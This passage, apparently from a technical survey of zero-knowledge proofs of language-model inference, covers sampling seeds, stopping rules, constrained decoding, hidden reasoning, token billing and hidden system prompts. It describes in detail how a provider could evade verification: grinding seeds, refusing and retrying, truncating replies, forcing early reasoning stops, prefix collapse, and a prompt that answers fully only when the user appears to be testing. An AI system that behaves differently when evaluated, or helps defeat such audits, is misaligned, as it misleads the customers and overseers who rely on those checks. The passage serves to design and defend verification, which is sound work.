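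Rounding differences between machines can change the chosen token even when everyone agrees on the seed. In the example at temperature 1, a u of 0.6645 picks "Unopened", because the boundary lies at 0.6652. If rounding on another machine turned the logit of "Please" from 1.00 into 1.01, the boundary would move to 0.6636 and the same u would pick "Please". An honest provider could then return a reply that fails strict verification. This problem can arise whenever u falls close to any boundary, whereas greedy decoding has it only when two tokens nearly tie for first place.

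The last difficulty is that sampling settings can change with each request. A provider can commit to the same weights for months, while the shop may want temperature 0.7 for conversation and 0 for looking up order numbers. A proof system that uses lookup tables needs a separate table of exponentials for each temperature, so it can't easily accept any temperature a developer chooses.

### Who supplies the randomness

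Suppose a proof system accepts any seed that the provider names. At temperature 1 the end token has a probability of 0.09, so the committed model ends the reply at this point about one time in eleven. A provider that prefers the short reply can try ten seeds and keep one that works. The probability that at least one of the ten picks the end token is

1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.61

With 25 seeds it is about 0.90. The attempts can take very little compute. If the token that matters is the first one in the reply, its logits are the same for every seed, and the provider only has to compute another random number. For a later token, the provider may have to generate the preceding text again, since a new seed can change that text too.

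The reply is a correct output for its seed, so the proof is valid and no single customer could find anything wrong. An auditor who collected many replies might notice that 61% stop at this point, when only 9% should.

Gong and colleagues assume a public seed that the provider commits to in advance. This stops the provider from choosing a seed in response to a particular question, but before committing, it can still try out seeds on questions it expects, such as "Can I return this?" from a shop's customers.

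If the client chooses the seed instead and the weights are public, the client can run the model privately with different seeds until it produces something embarrassing, then send that seed to the provider and receive a valid proof of the reply. The proof shows that the model can give this reply, but a journalist or a court might mistake it for evidence of how the model normally behaves.

### A draw that the customer can recompute

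In Solberg's system the seed depends on the client's nonce, a random 256-bit number that arrives with the question. Both sides compute the seed from the public statement with SHA-256, a standard hash function:

seed = SHA-256("seed", nonce, weight commitment, SHA-256(prompt), policy)

The provider can't prepare a favourable seed, because it doesn't know the nonce until the request arrives. It also can't get a second seed by switching to another weight commitment or policy, because the verifier compares both with the values it expects. If a client reuses a nonce for a different prompt, the two seeds have no visible relation.

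For each token, the server hashes the seed together with the token's position in the reply and keeps 30 bits of the result. This gives a whole number between 0 and about 1.07 billion, which takes the place of u in the example.

Solberg also replaces the probabilities with whole numbers. The top token always gets a weight of 4,096. Any other token gets 4,096 × exp(−d / T), rounded to the nearest whole number, where d is how far its logit is below the highest one. At temperature 1, "Unopened", "Please" and the end token get 4,096, 1,507 and 554, which add up to 6,157. The server scales the random number to this total and rounds down, so a random number 70% of the way through its range gives 4,309. "Unopened" covers the numbers from 0 to 4,095 and "Please" those from 4,096 to 5,602, so the server picks "Please". At temperature 0.5, the weights are 4,096, 554 and 75, which add up to 4,725. The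 same random number then gives 3,307, so the server picks "Unopened".

The proof must show that every weight matches the table, that the server calculated the position correctly, and that the position lies in the chosen token's section. None of these checks requires sorting the tokens, which stay in the order of their vocabulary numbers. The proof only adds up the weights of the tokens before the chosen one.

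The random number times the total can reach 2⁶⁰, far above the prime at which Solberg's arithmetic wraps around. The proof therefore splits the numbers into 10-bit pieces and checks the multiplication piece by piece, much as a person multiplies long numbers on paper. This adds 21 committed numbers and 18 range checks for each generated token. That is less work than handling the 152,064 vocabulary entries, each of which needs one weight and one table lookup.

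Rounding also gives a weight of zero to any token less than about 1/8,192 as likely as the top one, so the server can never draw it. Solberg counts this cut-off as part of the integer model. The policy does not include top-k or top-p, so developers could not use either setting.

These rules allow exactly one valid reply for a given prompt, seed and policy, so the provider has no choice in the draw. But because the nonce arrives with the request, the provider can compute the reply, see that it mentions store credit, and return an error instead. When the client retries with a new nonce, the provider gets another draw.

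Solberg suggests that clients defend themselves by either counting the refusals for each prompt or withholding the nonce until the server has committed to answering. A provider that kept refusing until it got a 9% reply would have to refuse about ten times for every answer, which a client would soon notice. But a single refusal looks like an ordinary server error, and it already raises the chance of the 9% reply to 17%. A client that retries with the same nonce avoids this problem, because the seed stays the same unless the prompt or policy changes.

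A provider that writes part of the prompt could also influence the draws. The prompt goes into the hash, so a different time of day in the system prompt, or an extra space, changes every draw in the reply. The provider could try several harmless variants and use the one that gives the result it prefers. Solberg's client has the whole prompt, but could rule this out only by checking it against an exact text known in advance.

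### A secret key and a margin for rounding

Song needs a different design to cover random sampling on ordinary floating-point servers without revealing the logits. The provider commits to a secret sampling key along with its other settings, and each proof opens the commitment without revealing the key to the verifier. The server feeds the key and values from the request into a pseudo-random function, whose results look random to anyone without the key. The server also adds a fresh 256-bit nonce so that these inputs differ each time. If the inputs could repeat, a client could keep sending the same nonce and use the replies to measure the hidden logits.

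Like Solberg, Song converts the logits into whole-number weights with a table. Song's rule then applies top-p without sorting the tokens. It finds the highest threshold at which the tokens with weights at or above it still make up the required share of the total weight, and keeps all of those tokens, including any tied at the threshold.

The rule draws each token in two stages. It first divides the vocabulary into buckets of 32 neighbouring tokens, adds up the weights in each bucket, and picks a bucket by the Gumbel-max method. This method adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each bucket's weight and takes the largest sum, so a bucket with twice the weight is picked twice as often. An inverse-CDF draw then picks a token from that bucket. Qwen3's vocabulary makes 4,748 buckets, and one call to the pseudo-random function supplies the random numbers for 16 of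 them, so each token takes 298 calls in total.

A single inverse-CDF draw over the whole vocabulary would be simpler, but it is sensitive to rounding errors. A small error in one logit moves the section of every later token on the line, and u can land in an unrelated token's section. This also interferes with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up servers, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. In a test with artificial logits and small random errors, Song found that the two choices matched 87% of the time with buckets of 32 and 55% of the time with a single draw.

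Song's target is to prove the new rule with 13 to 24 committed numbers per vocabulary entry, down from 218, but this has not been measured. On a server running a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the rule slowed text generation by 4 to 7%.

Because the server computes in floating point, the proof can't require one particular token. It computes its own logits and accepts any token that an honest server could have drawn, allowing for the largest rounding error such a server could make. In one test with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a generous error allowance, an average of 2.6 tokens passed at each step. The provider knows the key, so it can work out which tokens would pass and choose the one it prefers.

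How much a dishonest provider can gain from this depends on the precision of the logits. By Song's formula, a provider at temperature 1 could raise a token's probability from 9% to at most about 9.3% with 32-bit logits. With 16-bit logits, the worst case would be between 18% and 37%. Song therefore requires 32-bit logits and wants providers to publish this margin for each temperature. The margin grows as the temperature falls.

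The server's nonce gives the provider much more control over which token is chosen. The provider draws this nonce, so it can draw ten and keep the best one, which again raises a token's chance of being chosen from 9% to 61%. Song explicitly excludes this from the guarantee, along with other small changes that a provider makes after running the full computation.

Song's default threshold of one half also applies to tokens that break the sampling rule outright, so a 20-token reply could pass with nine wrong tokens. In the shop's case, the provider needs to change only one token, replacing "Unopened" with the end token so that the shopper never reads about store credit. An intermittent fault like the one at Anthropic would also pass if it affected fewer than half of the tokens in each reply. Providers can choose stricter thresholds, but lowering them all to one tenth raises the number of random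 checks per proof from 315 to 2,073 and takes about 6.6 times as much work.

These thresholds make sense for the cheating that Song mainly wants to prevent, in which a provider saves money by running less of the model. A provider that runs the whole model and then changes a word saves nothing, but a customer may care more about that word than about how much the provider spends on computation. Solberg's exact rule protects such a customer much better, but it requires public weights and an integer model.

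In the first version of Song's system, users can't choose the temperature, which is fixed in the committed configuration. A provider that wanted to offer temperatures of both 0 and 0.7 would have to publish a separate identifier for each. The provider could reuse the commitment to the weights, but in the current implementation it would have to repeat the proof that accompanies a new identifier, which took about an hour of GPU time for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The first version also lacks top-k sampling, which Qwen3 uses by default with k set to 20.

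## Where a reply stops, its format and its token count

A provider can also change what a reply means without changing any of its tokens, by ending it early. A server stops when the model picks a stop token (such as the end token), when the reply reaches its length limit, or when the text contains a stop string the developer chose. The shop might use "NOTE:" as a stop string so that shoppers never see remarks the model adds for staff.

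### The truncation argument

Suppose a relation requires only that each token was chosen correctly. For a reply with tokens y₁ to y_G, this gives one condition per token:

for every t from 1 to G, y_t is the token that the model and the sampling rule pick after the prompt and y₁, …, y_{t−1}

The condition on each token depends only on that token, the prompt and the earlier tokens, because the model can't use later tokens. If the provider cuts the reply after token k, the shorter reply has to meet only conditions 1 to k, which the full reply already met. The provider can therefore cut a valid reply after any token, and the shortened reply will still be valid.

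If the first sentence of the shop's reply is nine tokens long, the provider can end the reply there and still give a valid proof. The cut removes the exception for unopened items, so a shopper with an unopened item on day 40 would give up a valid claim. In a dispute, the proof would even help the provider, because it shows that the committed model wrote those words.

Solberg therefore adds a stopping rule to the relation. If the maximum length is G_max, a reply of G tokens must satisfy two conditions:

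- none of the first G − 1 tokens is a stop token
- the last token is a stop token, or G = G_max

With a maximum of 200 tokens, the cut reply fails because it is only nine tokens long and ends with a full stop instead of the end token. The provider can't repair it by adding the end token, because the sampling rule picked "Unopened" at that position. The first condition prevents the opposite cheat, in which the provider keeps generating text after the end token and charges for it.

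As with the temperature, the verifier must have the correct maximum. If it accepted a statement that gave the maximum as nine, the cut reply would pass. A reply that reaches the correct maximum can also end without a stop token, and its proof is valid. The client can recognize this case by checking the last token.

According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve has no such rule, so a reply that has been cut short still verifies as a shorter reply. A default FlashProve proof covers one token, so a customer could in principle check for a cut by asking for one more proof, showing that the end token comes next. A provider that had cut the shop's reply couldn't supply that proof if the model's first choice at that point was "Unopened".

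### Stop strings

Stop strings are harder to check than stop tokens because they don't always match token boundaries. "NOTE:" might arrive as a single token, as "NOTE" and ":", or with its first letters at the end of a longer token. Song's specification therefore searches the reply byte by byte, using a standard method that looks for several strings in one pass. The reply stops at the first position where any stop string ends. If two end there, the longer one counts, so with the stop strings "END" and "SEND", the text "SEND" matches the second. Tokens that a stop string removes from the visible text still count as generated tokens, and the sampling rule still applies to them.

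More than one reason to stop can arise at the same step, so the specification fixes their order as the length limit, then stop tokens, then stop strings. An empty reply is valid only if the length limit allowed no tokens, the client cancelled before the first one, or a public code marks the request as blocked by an outside filter before the model ran. If the client cancels partway through, it declares how many tokens it received and sends a hash of them, and the provider proves only those tokens. Because this declaration comes from the client, the provider can't cut a reply short and claim that the client cancelled.

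Song has implemented only part of this. The working version proves that a reply ended at the end token, at a marker that closes a tool call, or at the length limit. It rejects every request that contains the developer's own stop strings, so the shop would have to search for "NOTE:" itself after receiving the reply.

### Replies in a fixed format

Developers often want a reply that another program can read. The shop's website might request a record with an "outcome" field and supply a schema, a formal description of the record that lists the permitted values. In constrained decoding, the server works out at each step which tokens could continue a valid record and excludes the rest before picking one.

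A schema can change the answer as well as its format. Suppose the model gives "credit" a probability of 0.7, "refuse" 0.2 and "refund" 0.1, but the shop's schema permits only "refuse" and "refund". After rescaling, "refuse" has a probability of 0.667 and "refund" 0.333. The schema has removed the exception for unopened items, although the weights and the question are the same.

If the proof ignored the schema, an honest reply would often fail verification, because the unrestricted sampling rule would have picked "credit". Solberg's decoding policy has no entry for a schema, so it can't accommodate such replies. Letting the provider name the allowed tokens would be worse, because the provider could allow only one token at each step and obtain a valid proof for any text. The allowed tokens must therefore follow from a schema that the verifier knows.

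In Song's design, the schema is part of the public request. A fixed program converts it into an automaton with at most 128 states. Each state represents a place in the record and determines which tokens may come next. The program removes states from which the record can't be completed, so the model can't reach a dead end. For each token in the reply, the proof checks that it was allowed and that the automaton moved to the correct next state.

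This check is exact, but the check of the sampling rule covers only a random selection of tokens and tolerates some violations. A proof can therefore guarantee that "refuse" was a permitted value while giving weaker evidence that the model chose it.

For the randomly selected tokens, the proof also needs the complete list of allowed tokens, because excluding a token raises the probabilities of the others. Running the automaton on the whole vocabulary inside the proof would take a lot of computation. Song instead compares weighted sums, much like the earlier check of a matrix multiplication. With three tokens and the random weights 5, 11 and 7, a list that allows the first and third tokens gives 5 + 7 = 12. If the provider had also allowed the second, the sum would be 23. In the real system, a wrong list passes with a probability below 2⁻¹⁸⁶, and the check adds only about 8,000 committed numbers.

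The system supports common schema features, such as lists and strings of limited length and small ranges of integers, and rejects others, such as a requirement that all items in a list differ. Song tested this part by sending a request with a schema to a live vLLM server, and a separate program verified the proof. The test used six random checks per proof instead of the full 315, which is enough to show that the parts work together, but not that the system would reliably catch cheating.

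### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers usually hide this text or show only a summary, but still charge for it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes the rule in OpenAI's documentation that hidden reasoning tokens "are billed as output tokens", and a similar rule for Google's Gemini. According to *CoIn* (2025), a proposal for auditing such charges, these tokens often make up most of the cost.

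The hidden reasoning also affects the answer, because the model computes each visible token from all the text before it. If the reasoning reaches the shop policy's line on unopened items, the answer will probably mention store credit. If the reasoning ends sooner, the answer may mention only the 30-day limit.

In Solberg's system all generated tokens are public, so a provider would have to reveal the reasoning to prove the reply. Song keeps the reasoning in the witness. The proof numbers the reasoning and answer tokens in one sequence and applies the same sampling rule to both. The public statement includes the usage counts that the API returns, so it reveals the number of hidden reasoning tokens, which customers of these APIs already learn from their usage reports.

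Song tested this on a reply from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The reply had 116 hidden reasoning tokens and 10 visible ones. Generating it took 3.84 seconds, and proving it took 3,878 seconds, about a thousand times as long. A newer version produced the 450-second proof mentioned earlier, but its test reply reached the length limit before the reasoning ended, so the test doesn't show that the newer version can handle a finished chain of reasoning.

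The tolerance for wrong tokens could let a provider cut the model's reasoning short. The model ends its reasoning by producing a special marker. Suppose it would have reasoned for 1,000 tokens, but the provider forces the marker after 100 and the model then writes a 20-token answer. Only one of the 121 generated tokens breaks the sampling rule, because each later token is a correct choice given the text before it. By default, 105 of a proof's random checks fall on generated tokens, so they would miss the forced marker about 42% of the time. In the version without an outside source of randomness, the provider could retry with new random values until the checks missed it. Song tolerates small changes because the provider has already done the full computation. That reason doesn't apply here, since forcing the marker avoids generating 900 tokens. A provider that charges by the token would also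 lose the revenue from those tokens, so the temptation is greater with a flat monthly fee.

Long reasoning also makes the answer a smaller share of the tokens the threshold covers. In the test reply, the ten visible tokens were 8% of those generated, so even with a threshold of 10%, the relation would still hold if all ten broke the sampling rule.

### Reasoning effort

Some APIs let the developer choose how much the model should reason, for example "low" or "high". Song treats this setting as text that a committed template inserts into the model's input. The proof checks that the input contains the text for the requested setting, so a provider can't charge for "high" and insert the instructions for "low".

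But the setting only influences the model, which still determines when the marker appears. Song explicitly excludes the case where a model shortens its own reasoning under the correct prompt. A proof can show that the committed model stopped after 116 tokens and that the sampling rule allowed it to, but not that 116 tokens were enough, because the relation contains no standard for the right length. A developer could train a new version to reason less, publish a new commitment under the same product name, and prove every reply.

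The same gap lets a provider sell too much reasoning. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) defines token inflation as adding hidden tokens that raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer, and notes that this can happen even when the provider shows the reasoning. If the committed model is wordy by design, a proof confirms that it generated the extra words. The paper calls for auditors to check whether the total is reasonable and whether the hidden tokens contributed to the answer, which requires a judgement about quality.

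### Checking the bill

A provider can return an honest reply and still report the wrong token count. Suppose the shop's assistant used 400 reasoning tokens and 20 visible ones. If the provider reported 800 reasoning tokens, the output charge would nearly double and the reply would look the same. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a form of model substitution, since the extra tokens amount to steps that the real model never ran.

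Some audits don't require a proof of the computation. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test for visible text. The same string can be split into tokens in different ways, so a provider could report a longer split than the model used. The auditor sends a series of queries and compares the reported lengths with the average length the model would produce for the same strings. The auditor keeps a running score whose expected value stays constant if the provider is honest, and flags the provider when the score passes 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

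*CoIn* gives a trusted auditor a hash tree built from numerical fingerprints of the hidden reasoning tokens. The auditor checks the token count against the tree and tests whether the hidden text is relevant, to catch filler. It detected inflated counts with a success rate of up to 94.7%, so it missed some.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a more complete design, called TokenProv, for services in which an agent program makes several model calls for one request and a broker sends each call to a provider. The user first signs a policy that limits the models, tokens and spending. For each call, the provider signs a receipt with separate counts of input tokens processed, input tokens read from a cache, tokens written to the cache, reasoning tokens and output tokens. The receipt also contains the charge, a code for how the call ended, and a commitment to the result.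 The full design requires all of these to come from the same run of the registered model, which the provider can show with trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof.

The auditor then matches receipts one to one with the calls that providers accepted. This catches a broker that bills one genuine receipt twice and omits another, which checking each receipt separately would miss. To save time, the provider can put a commitment to the private data in the receipt and make the proof only if an auditor asks for it.

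Du and colleagues tested the system on five models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With signed receipts, it reached 94.4 to 107.4% of normal throughput. The figures above 100% presumably reflect variation between runs, since the system only adds work. That work took 54 to 66 milliseconds during each request. For a request with eight calls, postponing the proofs cut the time spent on the protocol before the audit from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds, though the total work stayed about the same.

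In the attack tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 manipulated bills and records. A simpler system that checked signed records against each other, without the proofs, also rejected all 1,600. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the record checks than for the proofs.

The proofs that Du and colleagues measured were also much narrower than the full design. They covered the arithmetic of the charges, a commitment to the accounts and a hash of the request, but not the model's computation, which is why they took about 0.15 seconds per call. If the provider wrote 800 in the receipt for a run with 400 reasoning tokens, such a proof would confirm that it had charged correctly for 800. Song objects to signed receipts in general because the signer is the party that might be cheating. The auditor also accepted false records in all 500 trials in which the agent program, the broker and the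 provider colluded to keep them consistent.

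## System prompts, chat templates and tokenization

Providers usually charge for both input and output tokens. In the shop's case, the shopper typed seven words, but the input was several hundred tokens long because it also included the shop's instructions, the policy page and the chat template. All of this text influences the reply, and a commitment to the weights doesn't cover any of it.

### From a question to a token sequence

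The server builds the sequence in two steps. First, the chat template puts the messages in order and adds control tokens, which are special vocabulary entries that mark where the system message, the user's message and the reply begin and end. The user's question, "Can I return this after 40 days?", ends up near the end of the sequence, between the markers that open and close the user's turn. Another marker then opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

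The tokenizer then cuts the text between the markers into tokens. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and joins neighbouring pieces according to a ranked list of merges. Suppose the list ranks u + n first and d + o second. The word "undo" then becomes "un" and "do". If n + d ranked above both, the same word would become "u", "nd" and "o". The model would receive different tokens and might answer differently, even with the same text and weights.

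A verifier therefore needs to check which tokens were used as well as the text they spell. The word "refunds" has seven letters and six gaps between them, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to split it into tokens if the vocabulary contains all the pieces. A provider free to choose among them could run the same question with many different tokenizations and keep the reply it liked best.

Most proofs begin after the chat template has been applied and the text has been tokenized. The overview *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a proof of inference as certifying that the committed model produced the output "on the given input". In Wang's system, the first proof in the chain covers the embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each token. Lim and Yong likewise connect the public tokens to the first committed values inside the model. In both systems, the input is already a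 token sequence. The weight commitment limits what the model can do with that sequence but doesn't show who wrote it.

### What a changed prompt can do

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI soon explained that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI then published Grok's system prompts on GitHub and promised stricter checks on edits and a 24-hour monitoring team.

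By this account, the cause was the prompt, not the weights. Each of those replies could therefore have had a valid proof that the committed weights produced it from its token sequence. Only someone who could read the whole sequence, or compare it with an earlier commitment, would have found the change to the prompt.

A sentence's position in the input, as well as its content, can affect a model's output. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models information about a person's demographic group in either the system prompt or the user's message. They tested 50 groups and found that the placement changed how the models described people and what decisions they made. A customer who knew every sentence in the input would therefore still lack relevant information without knowing where the template had put each one.

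Developers also deliberately use this layer to change a model's behaviour. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the programmer Willison (2025) observed that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model did before its developer added instructions against them. This is one reader's comment rather than a measurement, but it suggests that part of what users see as a model's character comes from text that a developer can edit in minutes.

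### Showing the customer the whole sequence

The simplest remedy is to make the entire sequence public, as Solberg does by having the client receive all the text and tokenize it. The proof ends in a claim about the input tokens, which the verifier checks against the sequence it holds. If the server put a hidden sentence in front of this sequence and proved the resulting reply, the check would fail because the hidden sentence adds tokens and shifts all the others. The client would reject the proof because it is about a longer sequence than the one the client holds.

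The client still has to read what it receives to confirm that its question is in the user's turn, that the markers are where the template puts them, and that the system prompt is acceptable. This means the shop can't keep its instructions secret.

Disclosure also makes it harder to save money by proving several requests together. In Solberg's system, one proof can cover several sequences of equal length, but the verifier needs to see all of them. If a provider combined requests from different customers, each customer would see the others' prompts. Solberg therefore limits such a batch to one client's requests, unless the verifier is an auditor entitled to read everything.

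Lim and Yong combine requests differently, by placing them in separate slots of one long sequence and blocking attention between slots. When they replaced the contents of all the neighbouring slots, the remaining slot's output stayed the same, token for token. But a prompt in a later slot could produce different tokens than it did when processed alone, because position numbers and rounding depend on where the slot starts. Lim and Yong therefore treat the slot layout as part of the configuration that a registry has to fix.

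### Committing to a hidden prompt

Song tries to keep the prompt secret and still prevent the provider from changing it unnoticed. The published identifier is a hash of a random salt and three roots:

model_id = H(salt, C_W, C_raw, C_cfg)

C_W commits to the weights in the form that proofs use, and C_raw commits to the weights as the server stores them. C_cfg commits to the settings that change most often, namely the hidden prompts, templates, sampling parameters and secret sampling key. Song puts the tokenizer under C_W, with other tables that change only when the weights do. When a provider edits a prompt, it computes a new C_cfg and keeps the other two roots, but the identifier changes.

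Each proof recomputes C_cfg from the hidden text, combines it with the other roots and checks that the result matches the published identifier. It then builds the model's input from the same hidden text, so the provider can't open one prompt and run another. The provider pads the text to a fixed maximum length so that the proof's size doesn't reveal the prompt's length.

This step adds little to the proof. For a model of about 0.6 billion parameters, Song puts it at 300,000 to 400,000 committed numbers, which covers the other hidden settings as well as the prompt. A full proof for that model contains about 1.47 billion committed numbers, so the step accounts for less than 0.03% of them.

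Song also specifies how the template and tokenizer turn a request into tokens. The encoding of a request distinguishes a missing field from an empty one and preserves the exact characters. The template divides the input into segments of different types, such as control markers, ordinary text and tool results, and the tokenizer processes each segment separately. Only a control segment can produce a control token. If a shopper typed the marker that opens a system message, the tokenizer would therefore produce ordinary tokens, and the model would not treat the rest of the message as the shop's instructions. Because merges never cross segment boundaries, the question also has the same tokens whatever the hidden prompt contains.

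The proof checks all of this exactly, but uses random checks for the model's arithmetic. In one test, Song ran 13 attacks on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, including one with an altered hidden system prompt, and the verifier rejected them all. The test used only 12 random checks, but that doesn't weaken the check on the prompt, because every proof opens the prompt in full.

The exact check shows which tokens entered the model, but not whether the model used them properly. Song describes a trick called prefix collapse, in which the provider sets the values computed for earlier tokens to zero from some layer onwards. In an 80-layer model, starting after layer 6 removes 92% of the computation for those tokens. Song estimates that the proof's accounting might count only about 4% of the computation as wrong, far below the default threshold of one half. If so, 105 random checks would all miss it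 with probability 0.96¹⁰⁵, or about once in 73 attempts, so a provider that can retry with new random values would soon succeed.

Song considers the trick too exotic to be worth preventing, and has not measured how it affects replies. A provider could apply it only to the system prompt, and the model might then largely ignore instructions that the proof confirms were in its input.

### What the commitment leaves unknown

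Even if the model processes the prompt correctly, the commitment only fixes the prompt's text and doesn't restrict its content. A shopper using a store's chatbot can't tell from a valid proof whether the store's hidden instructions forbid any mention of store credit.

A fixed prompt can also contain conditions. For example, it could read: "If the user seems to be testing you, list every option in the policy. Otherwise mention only refunds." An evaluator would receive complete answers and ordinary shoppers shorter ones, all with valid proofs under the same identifier, because the prompt is the same for both.

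The assurance that the prompt hasn't changed also lasts only as long as the identifier. A provider that published a new identifier every hour could use a different prompt every hour. It could also give evaluators one identifier and customers another, unless both checked the same public log. Song treats the time of each update as public, so customers can see how often something changes, but they can't tell whether it was the weights or the prompt because both kinds of update come with certificates of the same size. To show that only C_cfg had changed, a provider could reveal the salt and the three roots, which should not expose the contents.

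The commitment would be more useful against a change like the one to Grok. If xAI had used such a system and an employee had edited the live prompt without publishing a new identifier, every later proof would have failed. An employee with the authority to publish identifiers could still have made the change, but outsiders would have seen when it happened and could have asked for an explanation. Developers at the AViD workshop asked for this kind of protection against insiders.

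### Revealing the prompt, or part of it

A provider can most directly show what a committed prompt says by publishing it. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat products, and its archive goes back to July 2024, according to Willison (2026). xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, although Willison calls Anthropic the only major AI lab to do so. Published prompts can be incomplete. When Anthropic released the Claude 4 prompts in 2025, it left out the ones that describe the model's tools, so Willison relied on a leaked copy of those.

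Readers also have to trust that the servers use the published text. A commitment could confirm this, but in Song's design outsiders can't recompute C_cfg from the published prompt alone, because the hash also includes the secret sampling key. Song warns that anyone with this key could predict future random draws and learn about the model's hidden scores. The provider would need to prove that the committed prompt matches the published text without revealing the key. This seems feasible with little extra computation, because every proof already opens the prompt internally.

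A provider that wants to keep its prompt from competitors could show it to an auditor instead of publishing it. The auditor would check that the text matches the commitment, read it, and publish an opinion with the identifier. Customers would have to trust the auditor, and the opinion would lapse when the identifier changed, so a provider that edits its prompt every week would need weekly audits. The auditor should also test the model under the same identifier, because reading a prompt is an unreliable way to predict what a model will do with it.

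A provider could also prove a narrow fact about a hidden prompt, for example that it doesn't contain the words "store credit". But a prompt with the instruction "Mention no alternative to a refund" would pass this test and have much the same effect. These proofs are better suited to showing that something is present, such as a required safety notice, though the prompt could also include an instruction to ignore the notice.

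### Leaving the prompt out

Many proof systems do none of this. Song notes that zkLLM, zkGPT and FlashProve do not model hidden prompts. The standard statement that Gong and colleagues describe also does not include text that the provider adds. A provider that adds text anyway must either disclose it or prove a statement about a sequence that the customer can't match to the request.

A proof of the second kind provides very little assurance, because the provider could place this instruction before the shopper's question: "Reply with exactly this sentence: No, refunds end after 30 days." The committed model would probably comply, and the proof would be valid. Wang's private prompt has the same weakness if the provider can make a new commitment for each request. It becomes useful if someone other than the provider fixed the text beforehand or can open it later.

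Designers may leave the prompt out of the proof for several reasons, most obviously commercial secrecy. A long system prompt can take months to develop and may describe weaknesses that the developer is trying to hide from attackers. This is a good argument against full disclosure, but it doesn't justify leaving the prompt out of the proof, since Song's method checks the prompt without revealing it. The prompt may also leak anyway, as the Claude 4 tool prompts did.

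Frequent edits cause more practical trouble because each new identifier currently needs another hour-long setup proof, even for Song's small test model, although recomputing C_cfg is quick. Song plans a shorter proof for updates that don't change the weights. Until it exists, a provider that needs to correct a harmful prompt immediately would have to wait or temporarily serve replies without valid proofs. An hour's delay seems tolerable for planned edits, but Song has not measured how long the setup would take for a large model.

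The hardest problem is that every application has its own prompt. If a provider served 10,000 shops and made a separate identifier for each, the setup proofs would take 10,000 hours at this rate, or more than a year on one GPU, even for this small model. Developers often send their system prompt with each request instead of storing it with the provider. In Song's design, this makes the prompt part of the public request. The shop can verify the proof because it knows what it sent, but the shopper can't, because they never see the request.

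One solution would be to add the application's prompt to the statement as a separate commitment. The shop would publish the commitment on its website, and every proof would have to use the committed text. The provider could keep one identifier for all its customers, and a shopper could check that the shop had not used a special prompt for this conversation. Song's public statement has no entry for such a commitment, although a design with private prompts, like Wang's, could probably include one.

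Formatting and tokenization are also awkward to prove. A chat template is a small program with loops and conditions, and a tokenizer has to apply its merges in the right order. Proof systems are much better at addition and multiplication than at either task. But the verifier can format and tokenize public text outside the proof. A hidden prompt that doesn't change needs tokenizing only once, when the provider commits to it, as long as merges can't cross into the neighbouring text. The difficulty is therefore mostly limited to hidden text that changes between requests.

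### Templates and tokenizers as separate files

The publisher of an open model usually releases the weights, the tokenizer and the chat template as separate files. Editing the template or tokenizer doesn't change the hash of the weights, so two servers with matching weight hashes can behave differently.

For example, if a request has no system message, the template released with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Solberg's main test model, adds a default one that identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud. A developer who omits the system message may wrongly believe that the model is running without instructions. If the request contains an empty system message, the template leaves it empty, so Song's distinction between a missing field and an empty one affects the input here. Qwen3's template can place an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, which makes the model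 answer without reasoning first. Changing this setting could affect answers to difficult questions more than a small change to the weights would.

The tokenizer can change a reply after the model has finished. Suppose someone swapped the vocabulary entries for "Unopened" and "Opened" in the file that the server uses to convert tokens back into text. The model would choose the same token numbers, and a proof over those numbers would still be valid. But the shopper would read "Opened items still qualify for store credit until day 60." A client with a correct copy of the tokenizer would convert the numbers itself and notice the difference.

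Solberg and Song cover these parts of the pipeline in different ways.

| Part | Example of a change | Solberg | Song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | two words swapped | client uses its own copy | fixed together with the weights |
| Chat template | default instructions added | visible in the token sequence | fixed in the renewable settings |
| System prompt | store credit forbidden | visible in the token sequence | fixed in the renewable settings |

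In Solberg's design, the client needs an authentic copy of the tokenizer from somewhere other than the server. A signed manifest could provide one. The publisher lists every file in a release with its hash and signs the list. Anyone with the publisher's public key can then detect whether someone has altered, removed or added a file.

Unlike separate hashes, the signature covers the files as a set. Without it, a server could combine the current weights with a template from an earlier release, and each file would still match a hash the publisher had issued. A manifest could also include most of what Lim and Yong want in a registry.

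A manifest applies to the release, not to any particular reply, so a server can hold a complete, correctly signed set of files and still load a different template. To rule this out, the verifier must check each proof against values from the manifest. It must also either see the token sequence or require the proof to show that the sequence was built with the listed template and tokenizer. A system prompt that a provider or shop adds later can't be in the manifest, so it needs its own commitment.

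## Retrieved documents, tool results and earlier turns

The shop can commit to its system prompt months ahead because the text already exists. It can't commit in advance to which policy page a request will include, because the search program picks the page based on the shopper's question. Some of the material doesn't exist beforehand. If the assistant looks up an order, the result might be "delivered 40 days ago", which is true only on that day.

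A proof can therefore only make such text public, as in Solberg's system, or keep it hidden in the witness, as in Song's. Hidden text that the provider can choose freely adds little assurance, so the proof has to check it against something the provider couldn't invent for the occasion, such as a commitment to the whole collection of pages or a signature from the website that supplied the text.

### Four claims about one page

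Suppose the shop's policy last year allowed refunds for 45 days. The search program supplies last year's page, and the model replies, "Yes, you can get a refund until day 45." The weights, system prompt, template, sampling and stopping rule all match the commitment, so the proof is valid. The shopper sends the item back on day 40, and the shop refuses the refund.

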